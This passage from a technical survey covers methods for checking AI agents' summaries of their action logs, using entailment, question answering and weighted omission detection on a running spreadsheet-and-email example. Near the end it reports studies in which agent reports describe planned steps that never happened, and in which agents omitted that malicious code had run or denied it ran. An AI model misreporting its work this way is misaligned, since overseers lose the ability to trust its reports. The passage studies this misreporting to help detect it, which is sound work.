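- "The agent changed only one cell" is true, but E2 doesn't rule out other changes.
- "The agent did not delete the current report" is also true. No event states it, so it should score near zero, or higher if the model confuses Q3.xlsx with Q3_old.xlsx.

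Depending on the wording, then, SummaC can pass a false claim or reject a true one.

### Windows, groups and totals

One remedy for fused sentences is to compare each summary sentence with a window of several consecutive events. A window covering E4 to E7 contains everything needed to check the sentence about the export and the link. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) presents HallDetect, a method that uses windows of several sizes. A language model splits the text being checked into claims, and each claim is compared with the source divided into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts. This takes at most 31 comparisons per claim, however long the source is.

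For a session with 59 events and a report with four claims, SummaC would need 236 comparisons and HallDetect at most 124. HallDetect's smallest windows would hold about four events each in this session but 50 in a log of 800 events, which brings back the problem of long premises. Sliding windows of a fixed size avoid this, but their number grows with the log, and they miss evidence spread across more events than one window holds.

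Adding windows to SummaC would not catch S3, because the score is a maximum over premises and adding premises can't lower a maximum. As long as E7 remains among the premises, S3 will score at least 0.85. Extra windows can help only by raising the scores of true sentences that had scored too low.

HallDetect scores each claim by subtracting its highest contradiction probability in any window from its highest entailment probability in any window. If E5 contradicted S3 with a probability of 0.90, S3 would score −0.05. If any claim scores zero or below, the method flags the whole text. Otherwise it takes the geometric mean of the claim scores, which a single low score pulls down much further than it would an ordinary average.

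Subtracting contradiction from entailment creates its own problem on logs, because a failed first attempt can count against a later success. Suppose the tests fail, the agent fixes the code, and the tests pass. The claim "The tests pass" might get 0.97 for entailment from the second run and 0.95 for contradiction from the first, leaving a score of 0.02. Even if the summary's three other claims score 0.90, the geometric mean is only 0.35, and HallDetect flags a correct summary. The score would be the same if the tests had passed first and then failed, making the claim out of date.

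On a set of news summaries, HallDetect caught 96% to 100% of the inconsistent ones, depending on which language model extracted the claims, but only 58% to 64% of its flags were right. When applied to whole texts, the same entailment model caught 52%, and 83% of its flags were right. On summaries of dialogue, nearly four in five of HallDetect's flags were false alarms. Oukelmoun and colleagues did not compare HallDetect with SummaC or test how much of the gain came from the windows and how much from splitting the text into claims.

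Grouping events by object handles reversals better. For a claim about the PDF, the premise would be every event that mentions Q3.pdf, in time order: the agent exported it, tried to email it and failed, created a link to it, and emailed the link. A good entailment model should reject S3 when given these four sentences together. If the agent later removed the link, that event would join the same group, however many other actions came between. The group has to replace the single events, because if E7 also stays in as a separate premise, the maximum will again come from E7.

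Grouping events by object requires software to identify which names refer to the same thing. For example, Q3.pdf came from Q3.xlsx, and "the report" in the summary could mean either file. Copying and renaming files makes this harder. Checking a claim that compares two objects requires both groups of events. An object can also have so many events that its group is as unwieldy as the log.

Vineis and colleagues' method tracks a task's requirements through an agent's trace and represents reversals directly. It compares each requirement's status from one step to the next and records whether the requirement has become satisfied or has reopened, but it needs a language model's judgment at every step.

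An agent could instead name the relevant events itself. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) train an image question-answering model to cite the tool results that support each sentence of its answer. While preparing the training data, they tested each citation by removing the cited evidence and evaluating the answer again, and they discarded the example if nothing changed. This test would also work for a log summary, but it rejects good citations when two events show the same thing. The answers in their data average 2.4 sentences and 2.56 citations, so most sentences cite one result, and the study provides little evidence about claims that rest on ten events.

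For counts and absences, ordinary code is more reliable than any arrangement of premises. A program can go through the log once and add sentences such as these to the source:

- "The agent tried to send two emails, and one was sent."
- "The agent sent no email with an attachment."
- "The agent changed one cell in total."
- "The agent deleted one file in total, Q3_old.xlsx."

The second sentence directly contradicts S3. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes a related system that checks an agent's whole trace against rules and keeps totals such as the number of tool calls. One of its rules requires every entity in the final answer to appear in an earlier tool output. That rule would catch an invented file name but not S3, because Dana and the PDF are both real.

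Totals take negligible compute, but someone has to decide in advance what to count and how. For example, the log contains one email or two, depending on whether E5 counts. No list of totals can cover every "only" and "did not" that a summary might contain. A total of zero also means little if the logging software missed some events.

### Checkers since SummaC

The largest change since 2021 is that developers now train small models to check claims against documents. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes one family of these models, with training data aimed at claims that need evidence from more than one sentence. To make this data, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 split a claim into facts, and GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact that together, but not separately, implied it. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the sentences. Leaving out one sentence of a pair usually gave a document that no longer supported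 the claim. The training set had 14,000 examples made by this and a similar method, plus 21,000 difficult pairs from an existing entailment dataset.

The same paper introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten datasets of claims, most of them written by language models:

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Cost of checking 13,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |
| MiniCheck, best version | 74.7% | $0.24 |
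| SummaC, zero-shot | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| SummaC, trained | 62.1% | $0.85 |

SummaC's trained version did better than the zero-shot version on news summaries but was clearly worse here. Its 50 weights were learned from artificially altered news summaries and seem to work poorly on other text, so the zero-shot version looks like the safer choice for logs.

Splitting claims into single facts raised zero-shot SummaC by 1.2 points but lowered MiniCheck by 1.4, presumably because MiniCheck had already learned to check several facts at once. MiniCheck gives only two verdicts, supported and unsupported. That suits a benchmark with few contradictions, but a user who reads S3 would want to know that the log contradicts it. The benchmark also contains no claims whose evidence is widely separated, as it usually is in a long log.

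MiniCheck performed about as well as newer general models. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), it judged about 3,000 claims from biographies with 83.1% accuracy, against 84.3% for GPT-4o. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) compares it with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on eleven datasets. MiniCheck scored higher on five, lower on five, and the same on one.

Later checkers also write out their reasoning. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to give a short rationale before its verdict. It scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, just above the 77.4% scored by a version of MiniCheck seven times its size. The same model trained to answer without a rationale scored 57.5%.

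Reasoning did not solve the problem of counts. Rao and colleagues turned school arithmetic problems into 2,634 claims, half of them true, so that guessing would score 50%. Their checker scored 52.2% and MiniCheck 51.3%. Further training on scientific and arithmetic claims, including 398 from this set, raised the result only to 61.0%. About a third of the checker's errors on scientific claims involved negation or time. Much larger models may do better, but anyone using a small checker like these on logs should compute totals in code.

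A checker can also run before a summary is finished. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to judge incomplete sentences. It accepts the beginning of a sentence if some sensible ending would make the whole follow from the source. For the Q3 log, "It emailed Dana the report" is acceptable because the sentence could continue "as a link", but "It emailed Dana the report as a PDF attachment" is not. On two test sets of incomplete sentences, the model's F1 for unsupported text was 78.1 and 47.6, against 72.9 and 33.3 for MiniCheck. Using the model to steer a summarizer away from unsupported words made news summaries more faithful. The same approach could prevent some errors in log summaries, but it can't help when a sentence correctly describes one event and a later event reverses it.

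None of these results comes from logs. The nearest evidence is in *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026), which presents 48,741 examples of assistants answering from structured data returned by a tool. The paper also tests models that mark the wrong words in an answer. A small model trained on an older collection of errors, which contained no tool outputs, located the wrong words with an F1 of 44. The same model reached 79 when trained on tool examples. For values that contradicted the tool's output, such as a wrong number, its F1 rose from 22 to 72.

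Many of the errors in ToolHACE are artificial, and its training and test examples come from the same process, so 79 is probably optimistic for real agents. Ivanov and colleagues also warn that their findings may not extend to long tasks, and they did not test SummaC or MiniCheck. Still, the gap suggests that a checker trained on prose will miss many wrong values in a log summary, and that training it on labeled log summaries would improve it more than changing how it combines scores. The 435 coding-agent reports that Yang and colleagues annotated could be a starting point, though they are few compared with MiniCheck's 35,000 training examples.

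## Question-answering checks: QAGS applied to a log

SummaC scores each summary sentence, but a low score doesn't show what is wrong with the sentence. A question-answering check is more specific because it answers the same question from both the summary and the source. If one answer is "a PDF attachment" and the other is "a link", the reader can see the error. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced QAGS, an early check of this kind.

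### How QAGS reaches a score

QAGS works in five steps:

1. A language-processing tool picks ten names and noun phrases from the summary. Each is a possible answer.
2. A model trained on questions about CNN articles writes ten candidate questions for each phrase, 100 in all.
3. Filters remove duplicates, very short questions, and questions that a question-answering model can't answer from the summary itself. The 20 most probable remain. If fewer than 20 survive, random sampling makes up the number.
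4. The question-answering model answers each question from the summary and again from the source. It can only copy a run of words from the text or return no answer.
5. The two answers get a score for word overlap, and the average over all the questions is the summary's score.

If K is the number of questions, aₖ the answer to question k from the source and bₖ the answer from the summary, then:

score = (1/K) × Σₖ F1(aₖ, bₖ)

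Word-level F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers. In one of the paper's examples, an article about a knife attack names the attacker as Usman Khan, and the summary calls him Faisal Khan. The two answers share one word, so F1 is 2/4, or 0.5. The article puts the attack on "Friday" and the summary on "Friday afternoon", which gives 2/3, or 0.67. The wrong name therefore scores only slightly lower than the added "afternoon".

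### Results on news summaries

Wang and colleagues tested QAGS on 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 239 from XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries that reword the article much more heavily. Three crowd workers judged whether each summary sentence was consistent with the article, and the majority decided. A summary's human score was the share of its sentences judged consistent. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the human and QAGS scores, multiplied by 100.

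| Questions per summary | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41.6 | 15.6 |
| 10 | 41.2 | 15.5 |
| 20 (standard) | 54.5 | 17.5 |
| 50 | 57.9 | 17.7 |

The best of the older metrics, which count words shared with a human-written summary, reached correlations with human scores of 29.7 on CNN/Daily Mail and 13.2 on XSum. QAGS was a large improvement on CNN/Daily Mail, but based on its squared correlations, it accounts for about 30% of the variation in human scores there and 3% on XSum.

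The human scores may explain part of the weakness on XSum. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (interpreted like kappa), was 0.51 for CNN/Daily Mail and only 0.34 for XSum. XSum articles also lack some facts that appear in the summaries, such as first names, so Wang and colleagues had to add the original human-written summary back into each article before annotation.

Log summaries probably resemble XSum more than CNN/Daily Mail. The summary "Corrected a figure" shares no words with the log entry "changed cell B14 of Q3.xlsx from 4200 to 4800", whereas many CNN/Daily Mail summaries reuse the article's phrasing.

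To see where the method went wrong, Wang and colleagues read 400 of the XSum questions along with both answers. Just under 9% of the questions were nonsensical. The question-answering model answered 1.75% of the questions wrongly from the summary and 32.5% wrongly from the article. Asked what archaeologists had used to study ancient ibises, for example, it answered "hatchery structures" from the article, when the correct answer was DNA samples. In a further 8% of cases, both answers were right but worded too differently for F1 to match them. For instance, the answers about where the ibises came from were "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary, which gives a score of zero.

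With errors of this size, a perfectly accurate summary could lose a third of its score. Better question-answering models did not obviously help. The researchers tried models whose scores on a standard test ranged from 76 to 84. The strongest had the lowest correlation on CNN/Daily Mail, 51.4 against 55.2 for the weakest. With 235 summaries, a gap of four points could be chance, but the expected improvement did not appear.

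### Questions for the example log

Here are four questions for the Q3 summary. Suppose the log gives full file paths, as many real logs do. The answers are what a careful reader would give. The overlap scores ignore articles and punctuation, as the usual scoring script does.

| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the log | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what form did the agent send Dana the report? | a PDF attachment | a link | 0 |
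| Which file did the agent open? | the Q3 report | /home/sam/finance/Q3.xlsx | 0 |
| Whom did the agent email? | Dana | Dana | 1 |
| Why did the agent delete the old file? | to free up space | no answer | 0 |

The first question exposes S3, the false claim about the attachment, which SummaC would probably pass. A question-answering model can use E5 and E7 together to identify which email went through. But if it takes its answer from the failed attempt in E5 ("the attachment was too large"), it may return "the attachment", which has an overlap of 0.67 with "a PDF attachment". Long logs make such mistakes more likely. The model in QAGS can process at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, enough for perhaps twenty event sentences, so it would have to process a typical coding session in parts.

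Both answers to the second question are right, but they score zero. Suppose someone corrects S3 to say that the agent sent a link and removes the purpose from S4. The "why" question disappears, the first question now scores 1, and the remaining three average 0.67. The corrected part of the summary is accurate, but the file name mismatch in the second question lowers its score by a third.

QAGS would rarely generate the "why" question, because "to free up space" is neither a name nor a noun phrase. It might select "space" and generate a question about what the agent freed up. The log doesn't contain that answer either, so the unsupported purpose would still lower the score. If S4 had said "because it was outdated", QAGS would have no noun to select. A question such as "Who marked the report as a draft?" could test the actor in S2, and questions written from the log would test coverage. Factory,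 a company that makes coding agents, uses questions of that kind to test what an agent still remembers after its history is condensed.

Averaging hides errors here much as it does in SummaC. If only one of 20 questions is about the attachment, S3 can lower the summary's score by at most 0.05. The size of the drop also depends on how many rewordings of the same question survive the filters. Wang and colleagues often saw several near-identical questions about one fact, and a four-sentence log summary doesn't contain enough noun phrases for 20 distinct questions.

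### When the question contains the error

S1 has a subtler problem because its doubtful word, "corrected", is a verb, which QAGS would never test directly. QAGS would instead select "a figure" and generate the question "What did the agent correct?" This can easily be answered from the log as cell B14, but the question presupposes that the old number was a mistake, so QAGS would miss that this claim is unsupported.

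Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, studied this problem in two later checks with the same basic design as QAGS. About 26% of the wrong words in their news datasets were outside names and noun phrases, the only parts these checks test. When a question assumes an error from the summary, the check can also mark a correct word as wrong. For example, "Who received the PDF attachment?" should have no answer in the Q3 log, since nobody received one. The check then marks "Dana" as the error, although Dana is the only correct part of S3.

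One of the two checks, QAFactEval, accepted 93% of the correct phrases in CNN/Daily Mail summaries when the question contained no error. When the question repeated something invented by the summarizer, the figure was 65%. This hardly affects the verdict on a whole summary, because only a bad summary can pass its errors on to a question. It matters a great deal to someone who wants to know which part of a log summary to distrust. At that task, both checks did worse than a trivial program that flags every content word missing from the article. (The program would be no use against S3, whose important words all occur in the log.)

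Annotators wrote 2,186 questions by hand for 150 summaries, some as short as possible and some packed with detail, but neither kind located errors better than the automatic questions. Long questions tend to repeat the summary's errors, and short ones can be ambiguous. If an article mentions heavy rain in several counties, "Where was there heavy rain?" can get one true answer from the article and a different true answer from the summary. Logs seem more prone to this ambiguity than news because agents repeat themselves. Even in a log of eight events, "What did the agent try to email?" has two answers.

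Kamoi and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer entailment. They point out that a question that includes nearly everything in a sentence amounts to a weak entailment test with an extra step that can fail. Their conclusion seems right for news but is less clear for logs, at least if the alternative is SummaC's comparison with one event at a time.

### Training the question models on structured data

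So far the questions have gone to event sentences. Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues (2021), in *Data-QuestEval*, instead train the question models to read structured data. Their starting point is QuestEval, the check that SummaC overtook on news summaries. The obstacle is that hardly anyone has written questions and answers about tables of the relevant kinds, so they make their own:

1. Train a model to write questions about ordinary text.
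2. Take a dataset that pairs tables with written descriptions, and have the model write questions and answers from each description.
3. Attach those questions to the matching table instead of the description.
4. Train new models on the results, with each table written out as a line of text. One learns to answer questions from a table and the other to ask them.

For example, one input contains the entry "101_helena | discoverer | james_craig_watson". The model answers the question "Who discovered 101 helena?" with "james craig watson", and the description passes the check for that fact.

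Data-QuestEval also replaces word overlap with BERTScore, which compares answers using a language model's numerical representation of each word in context. Words with similar meanings get similar representations, so "France" in a table's "Place of birth" field can match "French" in the text.

The table gives correlations with human ratings of whether a description has the right meaning, again multiplied by 100. The sets of facts in WebNLG are small, and the fact boxes in WikiBio, which come from Wikipedia biographies, are about ten times larger.

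| Metric | WebNLG | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|
| PARENT, an older metric based on word counts | 64.0 | 9.5 |
| Data-QuestEval, trained on the same kind of data | 73.5 | 18.2 |
| Data-QuestEval, trained on restaurant data | 71.5 | 15.8 |

Rebuffel and colleagues emphasize the last row, where the WikiBio result is no longer statistically significant, and take it as a sign that the method doesn't carry over to data with a very different structure. But the drop from 18.2 to 15.8 is small. The drop from WebNLG to WikiBio is far larger, and it happens even when the models train on the right kind of data. Compared with WebNLG, WikiBio has bigger tables, noisier training descriptions, and test texts generated by newer systems.

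Logs share at least two of those features. A typical coding session has more than 200 values, counting four fields per event, and capable language models write the summaries. It would be unwise to expect results like those on WebNLG, even from a model trained on logs.

The training recipe also needs descriptions that match their data. If a description adds something the table doesn't contain, the model learns to answer questions the table can't support. Agents' own reports would therefore be poor training material, since they often contain unfaithful claims. Event sentences look safer. The template for E6 could produce "Who can open the link to Q3.pdf?" with the answer "anyone", which is right by construction. But each question would cover only one event, in the template's stiff wording.

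### Language models in place of the original parts

Few people would now build QAGS from its 2020 components. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) places it among earlier methods and notes that large language models now commonly check claims one by one. The question-and-answer format is still used, but a general model now generates and answers the questions.

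*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write four to ten questions with answers from the summary and rank them by importance. The instructions ask for a mix of what, when, where, who, how and why, so the question about the deleted file would have a fair chance of appearing. The model then answers from the source and must reply "UNANSWERABLE" if the information isn't there. Any pair of answers with a similarity of 0.6 or less scores zero, so "Faisal Khan" would get no credit for the surname.

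They tested this on the same two sets of summaries that Wang and colleagues had collected, and measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is based on how often the check and the people rank a pair of summaries in the same order. The best results, from an open language model with 32 billion parameters, were 0.31 on CNN/Daily Mail, against 0.17 for QuestEval, and 0.20 on XSum, against 0.18. These figures aren't comparable with the Pearson correlations above. Using a modern language model thus clearly improved agreement on CNN/Daily Mail but made almost no difference on XSum, the harder dataset.

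The checker can also send a mismatch back to the summarizer as an instruction. For S3, the instruction would contain the question, the incorrect answer "a PDF attachment" and the correct answer "a link". When Nguyen and colleagues revised low-scoring summaries this way, consistency scores rose by 28% to 47%. They measured the gain with the same check that had supplied the corrections, so the true improvement may be smaller.

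*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how well models answer questions from logs. It contains 208 logs, averaging 73 steps, of agents browsing the web, fixing code, querying databases and playing games. People wrote twelve questions about each log, and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered 72% of them correctly. Newer models very likely do better. The questions are also harder than most that would be generated from a summary, since nearly three-quarters of a sample of them needed evidence from more than one step. Still, a checker that misread the log even one time in ten would regularly raise false alarms.

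How a model accesses the log seems to matter as much as which model is used. In *LongMemEval-V2*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with questions about the work of web-browsing agents and the logs that held the answers. It got 65% right with the logs pasted into its input. It got 86% with short excerpts around the relevant steps and notes on the procedures involved, but people had marked those steps in advance. It reached 90% without that help when set up as a coding agent that could search the logs as files, though with a higher reasoning setting. Letting the model search the log is therefore probably better for checking a summary than pasting in the whole log.

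Those percentages exclude Wu and colleagues' false-premise questions, where the model has to notice that the question assumes something untrue. "Who received the PDF attachment?" is an example if the attachment failed. A checker for logs should have a separate reply for such questions, because "nobody, the attachment failed" gives the user much more information than "unanswerable".

### Matching paths, identifiers and ordinary names

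Even a model that reads the log perfectly leaves the problem of comparing "/home/sam/finance/Q3.xlsx" with "the Q3 report". The AMA-Bench results show how badly word overlap handles answers about logs:

| Model | Answers judged correct | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5-mini | 68% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 46% | 0.36 |

GPT-5-mini answered far more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-14B-1M, an open model from Alibaba, but its answers shared slightly fewer words with the reference answers. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct by comparing it with the reference. People checked 300 of its verdicts on GPT-5.2's answers and agreed with 92.67%. The judging model accepted 7 of the 95 wrong answers and rejected 15 of the 205 right ones.

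Splitting paths into words, a natural first fix, makes the problem worse. Split at its slashes and dot, the path becomes five words: home, sam, finance, Q3 and xlsx. "The Q3 report" shares one of them, for an F1 of 2/7, or 0.29. The path of a different file in the same folder, Q3_old.xlsx, shares four of the five and scores 0.80, so any cut-off low enough to accept "the Q3 report" also accepts the wrong file.

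Comparing answers by meaning is unlikely to fix this. BERTScore helps when different words mean the same thing, as with "France" and "French", but in a log, nearly identical strings can refer to different things. Two file names that differ by "_old" should have very similar representations. Comparing by meaning wasn't reliable on news either. In LongSumEval, comparing whole answers through their numerical representations cut the correlation from 0.31 to 0.18 on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries and to almost zero on XSum. That method is cruder than BERTScore, so the result doesn't rule out BERTScore for prose.

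A more promising approach is to compare objects instead of strings. Ordinary code can go through the log and list every name for each object. A file's entry might hold its path, the file name Q3.xlsx, the document's title and the storage system's identifier. Dana's entry would hold an email address, an account number and a display name. The two answers match if they lead to the same entry. Q3_old.xlsx has its own entry, so it doesn't match Q3.xlsx. Numbers and times also need to be converted to a standard format, so that "4,800" matches "4800".

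Some answers will not fit any list. For example, "the tests failed" and "exit code 1" mean the same thing, but matching them requires a language model. Wu and colleagues clean up fixed-form answers and compare them by string matching, and they use a language model for free-form answers.

Vague names such as "the report", which could mean either the spreadsheet or the PDF, are hard to check. A lenient checker that accepts either meaning would pass "the agent deleted the report" even if the agent had deleted only the exported PDF, while a strict checker would reject many harmless sentences. When a name in the summary matches two entries and the claim is true of only one, the checker could flag the ambiguity.

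## Detecting what a summary leaves out

Neither SummaC nor QAGS would lower the example summary's score for omitting the public link. In the invented SummaC table, none of the highest numbers comes from E6, so the summary would still score 0.69 if the agent had never created the link.

Wang and colleagues note that QAGS gives its highest score when a summary contains a subset of the source's information, and that it doesn't measure factual recall. In both checks, removing a sentence never creates an unsupported claim and can raise the score, as removing S4 did with SummaC.

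Omissions may well be more common than unsupported statements. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patient charts in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 unsupported statements. PolyTope, one of the six news datasets in SummaC's benchmark, also counts omissions as errors. It comes from *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020), which defines an omission as a missing key point. The trained version of SummaC scored 62.7% on PolyTope, while QuestEval, which also uses questions drawn from the article, scored 70.3%. PolyTope includes other kinds of error too, so omissions may explain only part of the gap.

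### Reversing the checks

A coverage check uses the summary as the premise and each event sentence as a hypothesis, like Dušek and Kasner's omission check. The model has to score every pair again, because reading SummaC's existing matrix along its rows would not give the same result. Entailment in one direction doesn't guarantee entailment in the other. For example, S4 entails "The agent deleted a file", but that sentence doesn't entail S4, because S4 also states a purpose.

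*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested a reversed entailment check on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair left out a chosen fact, such as a quantity or the reason for a decision, and the other kept it. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a checker gives a random summary with the omission a higher omission score than a random summary without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The reversed entailment check scored 0.640, barely better than the 0.609 from counting how many of the fact's words appeared in the summary. A small, older language model scored 0.552 when asked whether the summary omitted anything, without being told which fact to look for.

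Their own method keeps the summary fixed and edits the source. For E6, it would change "anyone can open" to "only Dana can open" and measure how much this lowers the probability a language model gives the summary. The probability should drop if the summary mentions the public link and barely change if it doesn't. The method reached an AUROC of 0.764 to 0.825 with four models. But harmless rewording also changed the probabilities, and subtracting that effect lowered the AUROC to between 0.591 and 0.624, about the same as counting words.

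The question-answering version draws its questions from the log. E6 could produce "Who can open the link to Q3.pdf?", which the example summary doesn't answer. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, do this for news. They generate a question for every name and noun in the article, discard those that their question-answering model gets wrong from the article itself, and calculate:

recall = Σ W(q) × A(q) / Σ W(q)

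W(q) is the weight of question q, and A(q) is the probability that the summary contains an answer to it, right or wrong. Scialom and colleagues chose this rule because a summary might write "ACL" where the article has "Association for Computational Linguistics", and word overlap would score that as zero. But in the Q3 log, the question "Who typed 'Draft' in cell C2?" could get the wrong answer "the agent" from S2, and E3 would still count as covered. QuestEval uses a second set of questions, drawn from the summary as in QAGS, to catch such errors. Its final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts.

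Three experts rated news summaries for consistency and relevance (how well a summary picks out the important information). The table shows QuestEval's Pearson correlations with those ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Questions from | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| The summary only | 46.5 | 22.2 |
| The article only | 30.5 | 37.6 |
| Both, with equal weights | 43.7 | 37.5 |
| Both, with learned weights | 42.0 | 39.2 |

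Each direction is better at the task it was designed for. The combined score does fairly well at both, but anyone checking a log summary should keep the two scores separate to know whether to distrust what the summary contains or to look for what is missing.

### Weighted coverage

A plain reversed check counts every event that the summary leaves out as a fault, including the routine ones. The usual remedy is to give each event a weight:

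coverage = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of event i, and cᵢ is 1 if the summary covers it and 0 if it doesn't. QuestEval's recall has the same form.

The example summary covers E1, E2 and E8. A lenient checker would also count E4, because a PDF attachment implies that someone exported a PDF. With E4 counted and equal weights, coverage is 4/8, or 0.50. If E6 has a weight of 5 and every other event keeps a weight of 1, coverage falls to 4/12, or 0.33.

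A shorter summary might read, "The agent sent Dana a link to the Q3 report that anyone can open, and deleted Q3_old.xlsx." It leaves out the changed figure, but everything in it is true and it includes the public link. It scores lower than the faulty summary with equal weights (3/8, or 0.38) but higher with the heavier weight on E6 (7/12, or 0.58).

Even with weighted events, averaging can hide an important omission in a long log. In a session of 59 events, where one has a weight of 5 and the rest have a weight of 1, leaving out the heavy event lowers the score by only 5/63, or about 8%. The weight of 5 is also arbitrary. For events the user has to know about, a list of the missing ones is probably more useful than any score.

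Good summaries also group events, which a reversed check wrongly counts as omissions. "The agent edited three files" doesn't entail "The agent edited config.py", so all three edits would be marked as missing. Ordinary code can merge similar events into one item before the check. But a group can hide an important event, such as the one edit that changed who can log in, so heavily weighted events should stay separate.

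### Who sets the weights

The simplest weights come from fixed rules. In PolyTope, annotators mark which part of a sentence is missing, and a table determines how serious the omission is. A missing subject, object, verb or number is critical, a missing place name is major, and a missing function word is minor. A developer could write a similar table for logs, with high weights for deletions, changes of access, messages to other people and failures that the agent never fixed.

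Such rules don't have to make reports much longer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched their 355,942 logged actions for irreversible commands, such as recursive deletes and forced pushes, which can overwrite other people's code. They found 1,148, about one for every five sessions. That search would have missed E6, though, because an agent can withdraw a link. A rule about deletions would also treat a temporary file the same as the user's only copy.

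Weights can also come from the user's request. "Send Dana the Q3 report" makes E7 essential. But weights taken only from the request would give almost nothing to E6 and E8, which matter because the user didn't ask for them. Any change to a file or its access that the user didn't request should probably get more weight.

How much an event matters also depends on what the summary is for. In *Small Models, Big Results*, Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025) summarize logs of phone and web use to recover what the user was trying to do. They want a summary to be faithful, comprehensive (containing everything about the user's intent that someone would need to repeat the session) and relevant (containing nothing more). Their main metric, BiFact, splits the summary and a reference description of the user's goal into facts, then measures what share of each one's facts appear in the other. This tests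 summaries of real computer actions in both directions, but it needs a reference and doesn't use the log. A public link that the user didn't request would be irrelevant to that kind of summary, but it might be the main thing a security reviewer wants to know about. Scialom and colleagues make the same point about a contract, in which the buyer and the seller may look for different things.

Weights can also come from human summaries. QuestEval learns to give a question more weight if journalists' summaries tend to answer questions like it. This raised its correlation with relevance only from 37.5 to 39.2, but Lin and colleagues had more success with the idea. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini label each sentence in the notes from 5,000 hospital stays by whether the doctor's summary reflected it, then trained a small model to predict those labels. For a new stay, the small model picks the 100 sentences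 a doctor would be most likely to include. A language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers them, and the system lists those it doesn't.

Two doctors reviewed the top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries:

| Weights from | Suggestions | Confirmed by at least one doctor | Confirmed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past human summaries | 250 | 141 | 71 |
| GPT-5-mini's own judgement | 250 | 83 | 17 |

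Learned weights clearly did better than a language model's judgments of what matters. The doctors saw no control items, so some of their confirmations may have been too generous. Nobody counted the omissions that both systems missed. Deciding whether a summary covers a sentence is also hard. On 300 sentences, two doctors agreed with a kappa of 0.65, and GPT-5-mini's kappas with those doctors were 0.45 and 0.41.

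For action logs, the obstacle is a lack of training data. Hospitals have decades of summaries by doctors, but hardly anyone writes careful summaries of computer sessions. Agents' own reports would be a poor substitute because a model trained on them would learn to leave out whatever agents leave out. Lin and colleagues describe another approach, MED-OMIT, which weights a missing fact by how much it changes a simulated diagnosis. A log version could ask whether knowing about an event would change what the user does next. E6 would get a high weight, since many users would restrict the link at once.

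### What agents' reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured unweighted coverage in real agent logs. They coded every step in the plan, the log and the report as one of six types: reading, writing, running commands, using the network, managing tasks or sub-agents, and other. Each session then has up to three sequences of types, which software can compare.

| Measure | Definition | Sessions | Mean | Median |
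|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Share of actions that no claim in the report refers to | 5,115 | 0.906 | 0.949 |
| Recoverability | F1 when a model reconstructs the action types from the report alone | 5,289 | 0.202 | 0.143 |
| Divergence | Share of planned steps that the log doesn't contain in the planned order | 2,646 | 0.357 | 0.333 |
| Repair | How much better the report fits the plan than it fits the log | 2,327 | 0.105 | 0 |

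The high omission and low recoverability figures mostly reflect how few claims a report makes relative to the number of actions. Each claim can match only one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions has an omission of at least 55/59, or 0.93, however good it is. A model that correctly recovered four actions from that report would have an F1 of 8/63, or 0.13. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Unweighted coverage is therefore a poor measure of whether a report is adequate.

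Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file and edits it twice but never runs the tests, then reports all three planned steps as done. All three reported steps match the plan, but only two match the log in order, so repair is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Divergence is also 0.33, because the agent skipped one of the three planned steps.

Across sessions, repair rose with divergence (a Spearman correlation of 0.55). The more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the work. This is partly due to the definitions, because if an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains the plan, so the report can't fit the plan better than it fits the log, and repair can't be positive. The six types are also coarse, and all the sessions involved coding. The result is still some reason to give weight to planned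 steps that never happened, which can't be found by checking logged events alone.

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on a routine data task in a workspace that contained a harmless stand-in for malicious code. The code ran in 62 of 90 runs. The final reports for all 62 should have mentioned the security issue, but only 13 did, and 3 of those 13 denied that the code had run. The agent had shown some awareness of the risk in 46 of the 62 runs, so failure to notice it can't explain at least 33 of the 49 omissions.

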